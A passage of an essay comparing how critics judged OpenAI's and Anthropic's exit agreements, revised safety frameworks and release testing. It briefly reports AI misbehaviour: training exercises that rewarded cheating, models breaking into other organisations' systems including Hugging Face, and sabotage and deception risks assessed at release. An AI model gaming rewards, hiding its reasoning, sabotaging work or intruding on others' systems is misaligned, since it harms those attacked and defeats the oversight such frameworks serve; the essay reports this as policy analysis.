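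Anthropic's agreements probably also affected fewer people, because the company was younger and smaller and because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss rather than to everyone who leaves. One person who left in June 2023 said Anthropic had never offered him one. OpenAI's former staff included people who had gone on to senior jobs at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, where their opinion of OpenAI could affect policy.

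It is hard to know how much criticism either company prevented. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that other pressures had mattered more, including ordinary duties of confidentiality and the fear that a company would stop collaborating or make life harder for one's colleagues. Those pressures could exist at Anthropic too, with or without a non-disparagement clause.

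Neither company seems to have specifically promised not to use such agreements, but both fell short of what they had said about themselves. OpenAI had talked a great deal about transparency and accountability, and Anthropic had presented itself as a company whose employees would hold it to account. A critic therefore couldn't excuse either one by saying it had never claimed to be different.

Both companies also gave a misleading first account. Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision, and many people refused to believe him. When McCandlish called the old agreements "unclear", Nanda replied that his own had been very explicit, but added that McCandlish might not have known about it. Altman had offered a similar excuse for himself. There was a good reason to treat the two men differently, since Vox had published papers with Altman's signature and nobody had produced similar evidence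 against McCandlish. Still, Nanda was broadly a fan of Anthropic, which may have made an innocent explanation come to mind more easily.

### Who objected, and how strongly

The OpenAI story reached well beyond the safety community. Business Insider and Gizmodo covered the leaked documents, and Fortune (2024) listed the company's treatment of former employees among Altman's recent troubles, along with a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson. The safety community also took practical steps. Besides the list on LessWrong, someone posted a call on the Effective Altruism Forum for lawyers to help OpenAI's current and former staff.

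Anthropic's agreements seem to have received little attention outside forums and blogs, and nobody appears to have published a similar list of its former employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote whole posts about OpenAI's troubles in May, but gave Anthropic's agreements a section titled "Oh Anthropic" in his July weekly roundup *AI #72*. His OpenAI posts also covered the resignations and Leike's complaints about safety, so their length isn't a fair measure of how seriously he took the agreements. The case came up again later, for example in Mikhail Samin's argument against Anthropic, which the post *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises.

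In the LessWrong thread, however, commenters criticized Anthropic. aysja, who had published the list of OpenAI's former staff, told McCandlish that he hadn't addressed the secrecy or the financial pressure, and asked who had been required to sign. Habryka said the secrecy was the more insidious part at both companies. Another commenter thought Anthropic should have disclosed its agreements when the OpenAI story broke, rather than waiting until someone exposed them. These commenters weren't judging Anthropic more gently, and aysja had pressed both companies.

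Other commenters were milder, mostly because the two cases really did differ. One listed what made OpenAI's conduct extraordinarily bad, starting with the amount of money and the threat to property that employees thought they already owned, and wasn't sure how much of this applied to Anthropic.

A startup founder defended the clauses themselves as standard. Both of the severance templates the founder had been given banned disparagement and kept the terms confidential. The founder had also asked Claude, which estimated that 80–90% of startups would have a similar confidentiality clause. (A guess by Anthropic's own product isn't much evidence, but the templates are.)

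By contrast, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had said a month earlier that company exit agreements rarely required such secrecy, and had compared it to American intelligence agencies' orders that forbid phone companies to reveal that they have handed over customers' data. The two descriptions came from different people, so nobody contradicted themselves. But whether keeping a severance agreement secret is standard practice or an outrage, this part of the agreements should be judged the same way at both companies.

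### Why OpenAI's case caused more anger

The threat to equity explains much of the harsher reaction to OpenAI. It gave reporters a simple story about a rich company threatening to take back money its workers had earned, and it would have made OpenAI's case worse even if nobody had cared about AI safety. But it can't explain any difference in how people judged the secrecy clause, which did much the same thing at both companies.

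Timing also helped make OpenAI's story bigger. Piper's first article came out the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned, when people were already wondering why former employees wouldn't talk, and the agreement seemed to explain it. Habryka's allegation about Anthropic didn't answer a question people were already asking, and by then secret exit agreements were no longer new. He also had no document to show, while Piper had hundreds of pages.

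A third possible explanation is that Anthropic's co-founder answered critics on their own forum and asked them to "keep up the pressure". This may have made people friendlier, but it also gave them somebody to question. Altman had also responded within about a day, so the speed of the reply doesn't explain much.

A more recent case at Google is roughly comparable. In October 2026, British staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, found a lifelong ban on criticism in their contracts after a researcher who had resigned over military work described it to the BBC. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion about it. Google told them it wouldn't enforce the ban against people who left. It removed the ban from new contracts but not from existing ones.

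The reports mention no threat to anyone's equity, yet the Washington Post investigated and other outlets picked up its story, including India's NDTV in *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. So a company can get a lot of bad press for such a ban without threatening anyone's shares, which makes the limited attention to Anthropic's agreements look more unusual. However, AI was much bigger news by late 2026 than in 2024, and Google's case also involved anger about military contracts. The coverage is also weak evidence of how the safety community would have judged Google in 2024.

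### What the differences don't explain

The hardest difference to explain is how the companies treated people who had already signed. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told most of its former staff that they were no longer bound by their agreements. Anthropic said it wouldn't enforce its agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and invited people with other worries to email its human resources department. A former employee who wanted to criticise how the company treated its staff, for example, would still have had to ask.

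Nanda noticed this at once and asked why Anthropic, if it thought the agreements were wrong for future employees, didn't free past ones from them too. Anthropic later released him from his whole agreement, but it doesn't seem to have announced a general release, and few people appear to have kept asking for one. Perhaps critics thought that hardly anyone was affected, or were reassured by how easily Nanda was released. But even after OpenAI promised a general release, critics had demanded proof that everyone had received it, and they accepted Anthropic's narrower promise with much less protest.

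## Weakened safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are public, so anyone can compare versions to see what a company removed, whereas outsiders needed leaks to compare the severance agreements. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024 and again, more narrowly, in May 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

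Both companies described their revisions as improvements, and critics agreed that some parts were.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Under its first framework, OpenAI scored each new model as low, medium, high or critical risk in several categories, including cyberattacks, weapons and persuasion. It could not release a model whose risk stayed high after safeguards, or keep training one whose risk stayed critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, called policies of this sort good and expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds.

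The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only two levels. A High model could make existing kinds of severe harm much more likely, and a Critical model could make new kinds possible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards.

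OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Under the old rules, a model posed a critical risk if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their interests. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" because it had limited the framework to harms that were severe and either immediate or impossible to undo. It said it would address persuasion through rules for its models' behavior, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

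OpenAI also wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

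Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about OpenAI's updated framework. Max Tegmark criticised the clause about rivals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly dropping its promise to test versions of its models that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. Such tests matter because someone planning an attack might fine-tune a model to make it more helpful. But Adler also said he was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework.

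Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's list of changes, because it was incomplete. He didn't mind that OpenAI had stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons so closely, but he was "definitely not okay with" the removal of persuasion. An AI that can convince people of almost anything could convince them that it is harmless, so the damage might be very hard to undo. He thought the new framework was "on net like a step backwards".

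He was kinder about the rival clause. He wrote that the clause "provides good incentives" if everyone could agree on which systems are dangerous, since OpenAI would have to say publicly that another company was acting irresponsibly. He wanted OpenAI to name that company, and he worried that OpenAI might use the recklessness of a competitor far behind it as an excuse.

Another forum review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, apparently by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, was milder about the document but harsher about the company. The reviewer called the rival clause "good", agreed with removing persuasion, and liked that OpenAI now considered what a misaligned model might do inside the company. But the reviewer wrote that OpenAI had ignored its promises to test fine-tuned models and to have independent auditors check its results. OpenAI now offered outside testing only where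 it thought a release warranted it, which the reviewer called "weaker but more honest". The reviewer still described OpenAI as "very untrustworthy on AI safety", with a history of abandoning promises whenever convenient.

Mowshowitz noted that the other companies' frameworks had never covered persuasion. OpenAI was therefore criticized for removing a protection that Anthropic had never offered. There is a case for treating the two companies differently, because only OpenAI had made a promise. But someone who worries about AI manipulating the public had just as much reason to complain about Anthropic, and for longer.

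### Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which was a set of safeguards. Anthropic had to adopt a stricter set once its models became capable enough to need it. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced" and said the company was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". SaferAI lowered its rating of Anthropic after the revision. On LessWrong, Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* started a detailed argument about how often Anthropic now had to test its models. One commenter complained that loose wording made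 it harder to say what Anthropic had "clearly committed to" when comparing companies. Someone also said that a defender's account of the original policy was not "a reasonable reading". If Stein-Perlman wrote the review of OpenAI's framework six months later, he read both documents in the same close way.

Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, but the timing was bad. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the model against theft by some employees who already had access to the systems that handle it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't quietly weaken a standard just before having to meet it.

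Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, later wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard was meant to cover. Some thought it included sophisticated insiders, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. So the change may have been an honest clarification. But Anthropic made it in the week the rule started to apply, which made it hard for critics to trust. Greenblatt's complaint would have been fair against any company that did the same.

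A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, also accused Anthropic of not keeping its 2023 commitment to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic had reached ASL-3, but its public policy still didn't define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

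This reply had some merit, because Anthropic had named some capabilities that would call for more than ASL-3, such as the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. But it hadn't explained which safeguards it would then need. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had "intentionally left the later ASLs (ASL-4 and beyond) largely undefined", so the critics were right about the gap. Whether this broke a promise depends on whether a company can retire a promise by revising the document that contains it. Nine months later, people were arguing about the same issue, with much more at stake.

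### The end of the promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. It later called the policy "a public commitment" not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, contains no such commitment.

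*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, compares the versions. Anthropic now separates its unconditional commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model, which Anthropic had planned for ASL-4, is now only a recommendation. Anthropic will adopt these stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead over them. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

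Anthropic offered two new kinds of document in return. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, though they are not "hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are and explain why Anthropic went ahead with them. They also cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significantly more risk than the public ones. The reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances.

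Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its policy, along with references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no explanation, and they suggested that it may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI explained why it dropped persuasion but still got bad press. This looks like slightly gentler treatment of Anthropic, though cyber operations had never been a formal category in its policy, and Mowshowitz had been just as relaxed when OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons.

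Anthropic gave three main reasons for giving up the old structure. First, it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 weakly, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

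Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn.

### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had helped devise policies of this kind in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and he led the work on version 3.0. He defended it in a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said he had pushed for the change for about a year and thought it would make AI safer, while many of its other supporters accepted it reluctantly.

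He argued in part that the old promise had distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, the policy might have forced the company to pause for years. He felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't crossed it, or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made an unreasonable decision so far, but he expected the pressure to grow.

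He also doubted that pausing alone would do much good. Anthropic would probably be unable to show that its models were safe long before it could convince anyone else that they were dangerous. If it stopped then, he thought, it would look alarmist, and some of its competitors would be pleased. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he had little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance, and a company that guesses wrong may take expensive measures that make nobody safer.

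As for the broken promise, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, which from the start included an exception in case rivals acted recklessly. He admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He wished people would ask whether a revision was a good idea without assuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

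Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought Karnofsky's argument missed the point of making promises. In his view, public anger enforces a voluntary policy, but Karnofsky treated it as one more reason to stop making commitments.

The argument about distorted judgement is strong, and it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because any company that has to stop work when it finds danger has a reason not to find it. But the problem was foreseeable, and Anthropic enjoyed the goodwill from its promise for more than two years before facing the consequences in February 2026.

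### How the safety community took version 3.0

Many people in the community were angry. Mowshowitz wrote a post about the loss of trust before discussing the new policy's contents in another. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change openly but said the company "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He wrote that from then on there would be "no commitments, only statements of intent".

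Oliver Habryka produced the best evidence that this was more than a misunderstanding. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. He also found an old exchange in which someone had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that he was disappointed by the "exceedingly lazy takes". After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

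Hubinger had also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka had set up a prediction market on the question, and by the time Mowshowitz wrote, it stood at about 0%. This is the closest the framework dispute comes to testing people's trust in Anthropic against outcomes, since they gave it the benefit of the doubt on a promise that did not hold.

Even so, Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered "obviously unworkable", but that people should hold the company accountable for having promised it. According to Mowshowitz, essentially nobody thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would.

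Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A LessWrong user looked for a written prediction and found none. Habryka remembered Yudkowsky making such predictions to about thirty people at an event in 2024. That is decent evidence for people who were there, but others have little they can check.

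The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments held only in a favourable environment. He said the company had used those commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, answered that there had been no single moment of decision, but that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. He conceded that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and wrote that this "merits criticism".

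So for about a year, Anthropic's staff knew that the company might drop a promise that outsiders were still relying on. Companies discuss many changes they never make, but Anthropic still deserves less credit for telling people in advance.

Williams and Freund were milder. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy, reasoning roughly that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise on paper and then use the exception for reckless rivals, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred.

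They still complained that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own work, and that other companies might use its example to weaken their frameworks without publishing anything in return. They also wrote that if Anthropic really believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should push harder for regulation. They had been less worried than others about the lost promise partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to keep it.

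A few people thought better of Anthropic after the change. One commenter had always found the old commitments slightly "off" and found the new policy refreshing. The commenter thought people had a right to be upset with Anthropic for making the promises, but not for correcting them. Another replied that people had made donations and career choices because of the old policy, and that the company had kept taking in money until it was about to break its own rules. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, went further than the first commenter. He thought a multilateral deal to slow AI was no longer plausible, and that "racing is the right move" for Anthropic.

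OpenAI had received much the same praise for honesty a year before Anthropic did. The reviewer on LessWrong called its new position on outside testing "more honest", and Mowshowitz gave it credit for being clear that the framework didn't bind the company. People in this community like companies to say what they will really do, even when they dislike the plans.

The press was no gentler. Mowshowitz reported that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The Wall Street Journal reported in its headline that the company was dialling back its commitments, and TIME reported that it was dropping the "central pledge" of its main safety policy. If the safety community had been covering for Anthropic, its writers would probably have been noticeably softer than these reporters. Some were, but Mowshowitz, Habryka, Yudkowsky and Tegmark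 were not.

### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

Both companies have said that a competitor's behaviour could justify weaker safeguards of their own. The table shows how the permission grew.

| Policy | When the company could fall short of its own standard |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without "equivalent" safeguards |
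| OpenAI, April 2025 | If another developer built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI stayed more protective than that developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whenever other companies hadn't adopted the stronger safeguards and Anthropic had no clear lead |

OpenAI's clause closely resembles the one Anthropic had adopted six months earlier. In some ways OpenAI's was stricter, since it required the company to remain safer than the rival, whereas Anthropic had promised to press the American government for regulation. Yet Fortune reported on OpenAI's clause, and Tegmark responded to it publicly. Anthropic's clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund found that many people continued to treat Anthropic's promise to pause as binding.

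Anthropic's policy already contained a permission that critics treated as a warning sign at OpenAI, and far fewer people seem to have cared. This looks more like leniency than anything else in the framework dispute. Some of it was surely inattention, since OpenAI put its clause in the announcement, where reporters would see it, while Anthropic's announcement stressed the commitment it was keeping. But Anthropic's permission was in a footnote, and people in the safety community pride themselves on reading footnotes. Those who told others that the policy bound Anthropic either hadn't read this one or didn't expect Anthropic to use the permission. In the second case, they would be trusting Anthropic with a power they wouldn't trust to OpenAI.

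The forum reviewers don't fit this pattern, because they approved of OpenAI's clause. Mowshowitz was harsher about Anthropic in 2026 than he had been about OpenAI in 2025. He feared that pointing at the other companies would become "a basically universal excuse" to go ahead however great the danger. But Anthropic's change differed from OpenAI's, because Anthropic was now willing to be the first to reach a dangerous capability without the safeguards it thought the whole industry should have. OpenAI's clause applied only after another company had behaved badly, and OpenAI still had to stay safer than that company.

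### Whether a firmer promise deserves harsher criticism

Anthropic had promised more than OpenAI in public, and its staff promised still more in private. People took jobs there, or stopped criticising those who did, partly because of these promises. Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, said employees had told him in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI, and had later cited the RSP as the reason not to worry. Someone who gave up a career elsewhere because of such assurances has a complaint against Anthropic that hardly anybody has against OpenAI.

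The stakes were also higher by 2026. When OpenAI revised its framework, it said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable of posing severe risks. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had been using ASL-3 safeguards for nine months because it couldn't rule out that its models would help someone make a weapon. It was much closer than OpenAI had been to having to pause.

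But OpenAI had made promises too, to have independent auditors check its results and to test fine-tuned models. According to the reviewer on LessWrong, it ignored both promises and then removed them. That is arguably worse than what Anthropic did, since Anthropic changed its policy before it reached the point of having to pause. Adler and the LessWrong reviewer complained, but OpenAI's broken promises caused far less uproar than version 3.0 did. One of Mowshowitz's readers found this very distressing, and commented that the community was punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than it would "punish openai for laughing at the idea of safety".

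The reader's point is stronger about danger than about honesty. If the complaint is that a company might release something catastrophic, its past promises are irrelevant, and a company with weak rules deserves as much criticism as one that has just weakened them. If the complaint is that a company misled people, the one that made the bigger promise and benefited more from it deserves more criticism. Much of the criticism of version 3.0 mixed the two complaints. Williams and Freund separated them better than most, which may be why they were less angry.

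Mowshowitz wrote at length about both companies' revisions, so it is possible to compare one critic with himself.

| | On OpenAI in 2025 | On Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the document is worth | Leadership "will do what it wants" | "only statements of intent" |
| Candour | Much better than pretending to make commitments | Better than silently breaking them later |
| Rivals as a justification | Good incentives, but open to abuse | Likely to excuse almost anything |
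| Trust in the leaders | They have "very much not earned" it | He expects them to do much better than their least responsible rival |

He judged the two documents in nearly the same terms, sometimes using the same phrases. In each post he wrote that reality doesn't grade on a curve, meaning that being better than a bad competitor won't save anyone. But he expected the people in charge of the two companies to act differently, which is fair if the companies' records justify it. He also lowered his trust in Anthropic after version 3.0, as he should have if he was weighing the evidence.

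Tegmark has criticised both companies. He criticised OpenAI's rival clause in 2025, and in 2026 he mocked Anthropic with a joke about a company that says people can trust its promises and two years later says "Nvm".

### OpenAI's rewrite in 2026

Neither company restored what it had removed, but OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, OpenAI had determined that a forthcoming system called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

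By then some governments had begun to require published frameworks. OpenAI has a separate document for meeting legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it said it would keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The voluntary frameworks still matter where a company has promised more than the law requires, as OpenAI did with its rule about Critical models.

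In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. It was still rewriting the framework when it said that Astra might have reached it. This case is closer to version 3.0 than OpenAI's April 2025 revision is, because in both cases a company rewrote its rules when a promise to stop was about to constrain it. Anthropic's defenders said in February that rules written years in advance turn out to fit badly when they have to be applied, and anyone who accepted that argument from Anthropic should be willing to consider it from OpenAI. Likewise, people who called version 3.0 a broken promise have to ask what happened to OpenAI's promise to halt.

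## Releases and safety tests criticised as careless

People who call a release careless may mean that the company tested the model too little, published too little about the tests, or shouldn't have released so capable a model at all. A company can test a model for months and publish nothing, and even a well-tested, well-documented model can speed up the AI race. Critics have mostly accused OpenAI of rushing tests and failing to publish documentation. The best-known complaint against Anthropic is that it advanced the frontier of AI capabilities after letting people believe it wouldn't. Counting complaints about "reckless releases" would therefore combine quite different acts.

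### Hurried testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. One insider thought the company had failed at its own process. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to finish the tests but was a bad way to work. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

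The Financial Times reported a similar story in April 2025, days before OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. It said that OpenAI now gave some testers only days, whereas it had given testers of GPT-4 months. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time.

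Nobody seems to have leaked a comparable story about Anthropic, but the company has published one itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the exercises its models learn from by trial and error. By the spring, the company was producing these exercises faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating and others were broken. In some training runs, Anthropic had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

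In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these exercises for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those in use. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed automated warnings afterwards that turned out to be correct. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents of summer 2026, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems.

Both companies had more work than they had time to check. Anthropic stopped for a month when it noticed, which is a good reason to judge it less harshly. But the public heard about OpenAI's problem from insiders who thought the company had behaved badly, and about Anthropic's from the company's own post, which also described the fix. If Anthropic's readers were calmer, it may be because the company behaved better, or just because it presented the problem better.

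### Missing system cards, with Google for comparison

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. It said the model wasn't at the frontier and so didn't need one. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards, though voluntary, were the main way outsiders learned about a company's safety work. Others objected that a system card was more useful because GPT-4.1 was better at programming than its predecessors. A month later OpenAI opened a web page of safety results that included those for GPT-4.1.

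Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks earlier, in late March 2025, was arguably worse. Google published no model card (its name for a system card) until mid-April, and that first card had little detail. Google said the early release was experimental. It couldn't use OpenAI's excuse that the model was not at the frontier, because it had called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model.

At least on documentation, critics don't appear to have held OpenAI to a harsher standard. If anything, they were harder on Google, whose model was more capable than GPT-4.1 and whose promise was clearer. The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British lawmakers signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused the company of breaking an international pledge on AI safety. GPT-4.1 drew no response on that scale.

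The comparison can't show whether critics would have been softer on Anthropic for the same conduct, because Anthropic usually published a long system card on the day of release. Critics who complained about GPT-4.1 but not about Claude were judging different conduct.

### Two judgement calls on the same day

The most comparable releases are OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which both came out on 5 February 2026. Each company had to decide whether its model had an ability that would require stronger safeguards, and neither had a good test for that ability.

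OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its users or sabotaging their work. It said OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place. If so, OpenAI also broke California law, because SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

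OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that could also work on its own for long stretches. It had no definitive test of that ability, but substitute tests and its experts' opinions suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

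Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior AI researcher, because a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of still more dangerous models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes strong abilities in software engineering and multi-step research tasks. The model did so well on Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied largely on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Critics objected that this was a small group judging their employer's product.

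Anthropic did take one precaution by writing a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as though the model had crossed the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model.

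METR (2026) later examined Anthropic's wider argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its updated review, METR anticipated the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to its public report.

Anthropic's later models drew the same complaint. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger comment from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. She said that, from her reading of METR's research and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

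This weakens the case for trusting Anthropic's own judgment of when its models cross a threshold, though it doesn't prove that the company was wrong about Opus 4.6. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Opus 4.6 came out four months into that period.

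Both companies relied on expert opinion where their tests were inadequate, and both concluded that they could release. The Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law, while Anthropic's most careful critic was an evaluator that mostly agreed with the company's conclusion. Part of this difference is easy to justify, because Anthropic had done some of the work that the stricter standard would have required, and OpenAI was accused of skipping it. The Midas Project also does not obviously favour Anthropic, since its founder signed the open letter against the company nine months later.

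Still, a poll of 16 employees is an odd basis for an important safety decision. It would be a good case for a name-swap test, because readers who found it acceptable at Anthropic might find it laughable at OpenAI.

### What Anthropic had said about the frontier

Claude 3 came out on 4 March 2024. Anthropic published benchmark scores on which the largest version beat GPT-4, which was then a year old. The release upset many people in the safety community, who had believed Anthropic would not push the frontier forward.

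Several of them had heard this from people at the company. Ruben Bloom of LessWrong remembered employees saying so in 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, the early investor, said he had got the same understanding from Dario Amodei. One critic on LessWrong said Anthropic employees had agreed that this was the implication, but did not name them because they hadn't said so publicly.

The written record is weaker. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic described holding back the first Claude. It also wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Neither statement rules out releasing the most capable model available. The Responsible Scaling Policy, published later that year, allowed the company to build stronger models if it had the right safeguards.

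The LessWrong critic accepted that the policy was consistent with pushing the frontier, but said it was also consistent with staying behind. The critic thought a company that had changed its mind about something so important should have said so plainly, and suspected that Anthropic had not done so because its earlier position was only ever a "vibe", which had helped it attract money and staff without committing it to anything.

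A defender answered that an implication or impression is much weaker than a commitment, and that the safety community, including some members at Anthropic, may have been wishful in its thinking. The critic thought that a company building something that might kill everyone owed firm commitments to the public. The defender replied that if Anthropic believed stopping would be dangerous too, it could demand equally high standards from people trying to stop it, and that some of its critics hadn't met them.

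It would be easier to judge this dispute if anyone had produced a message from 2022 with the promise in it.

 

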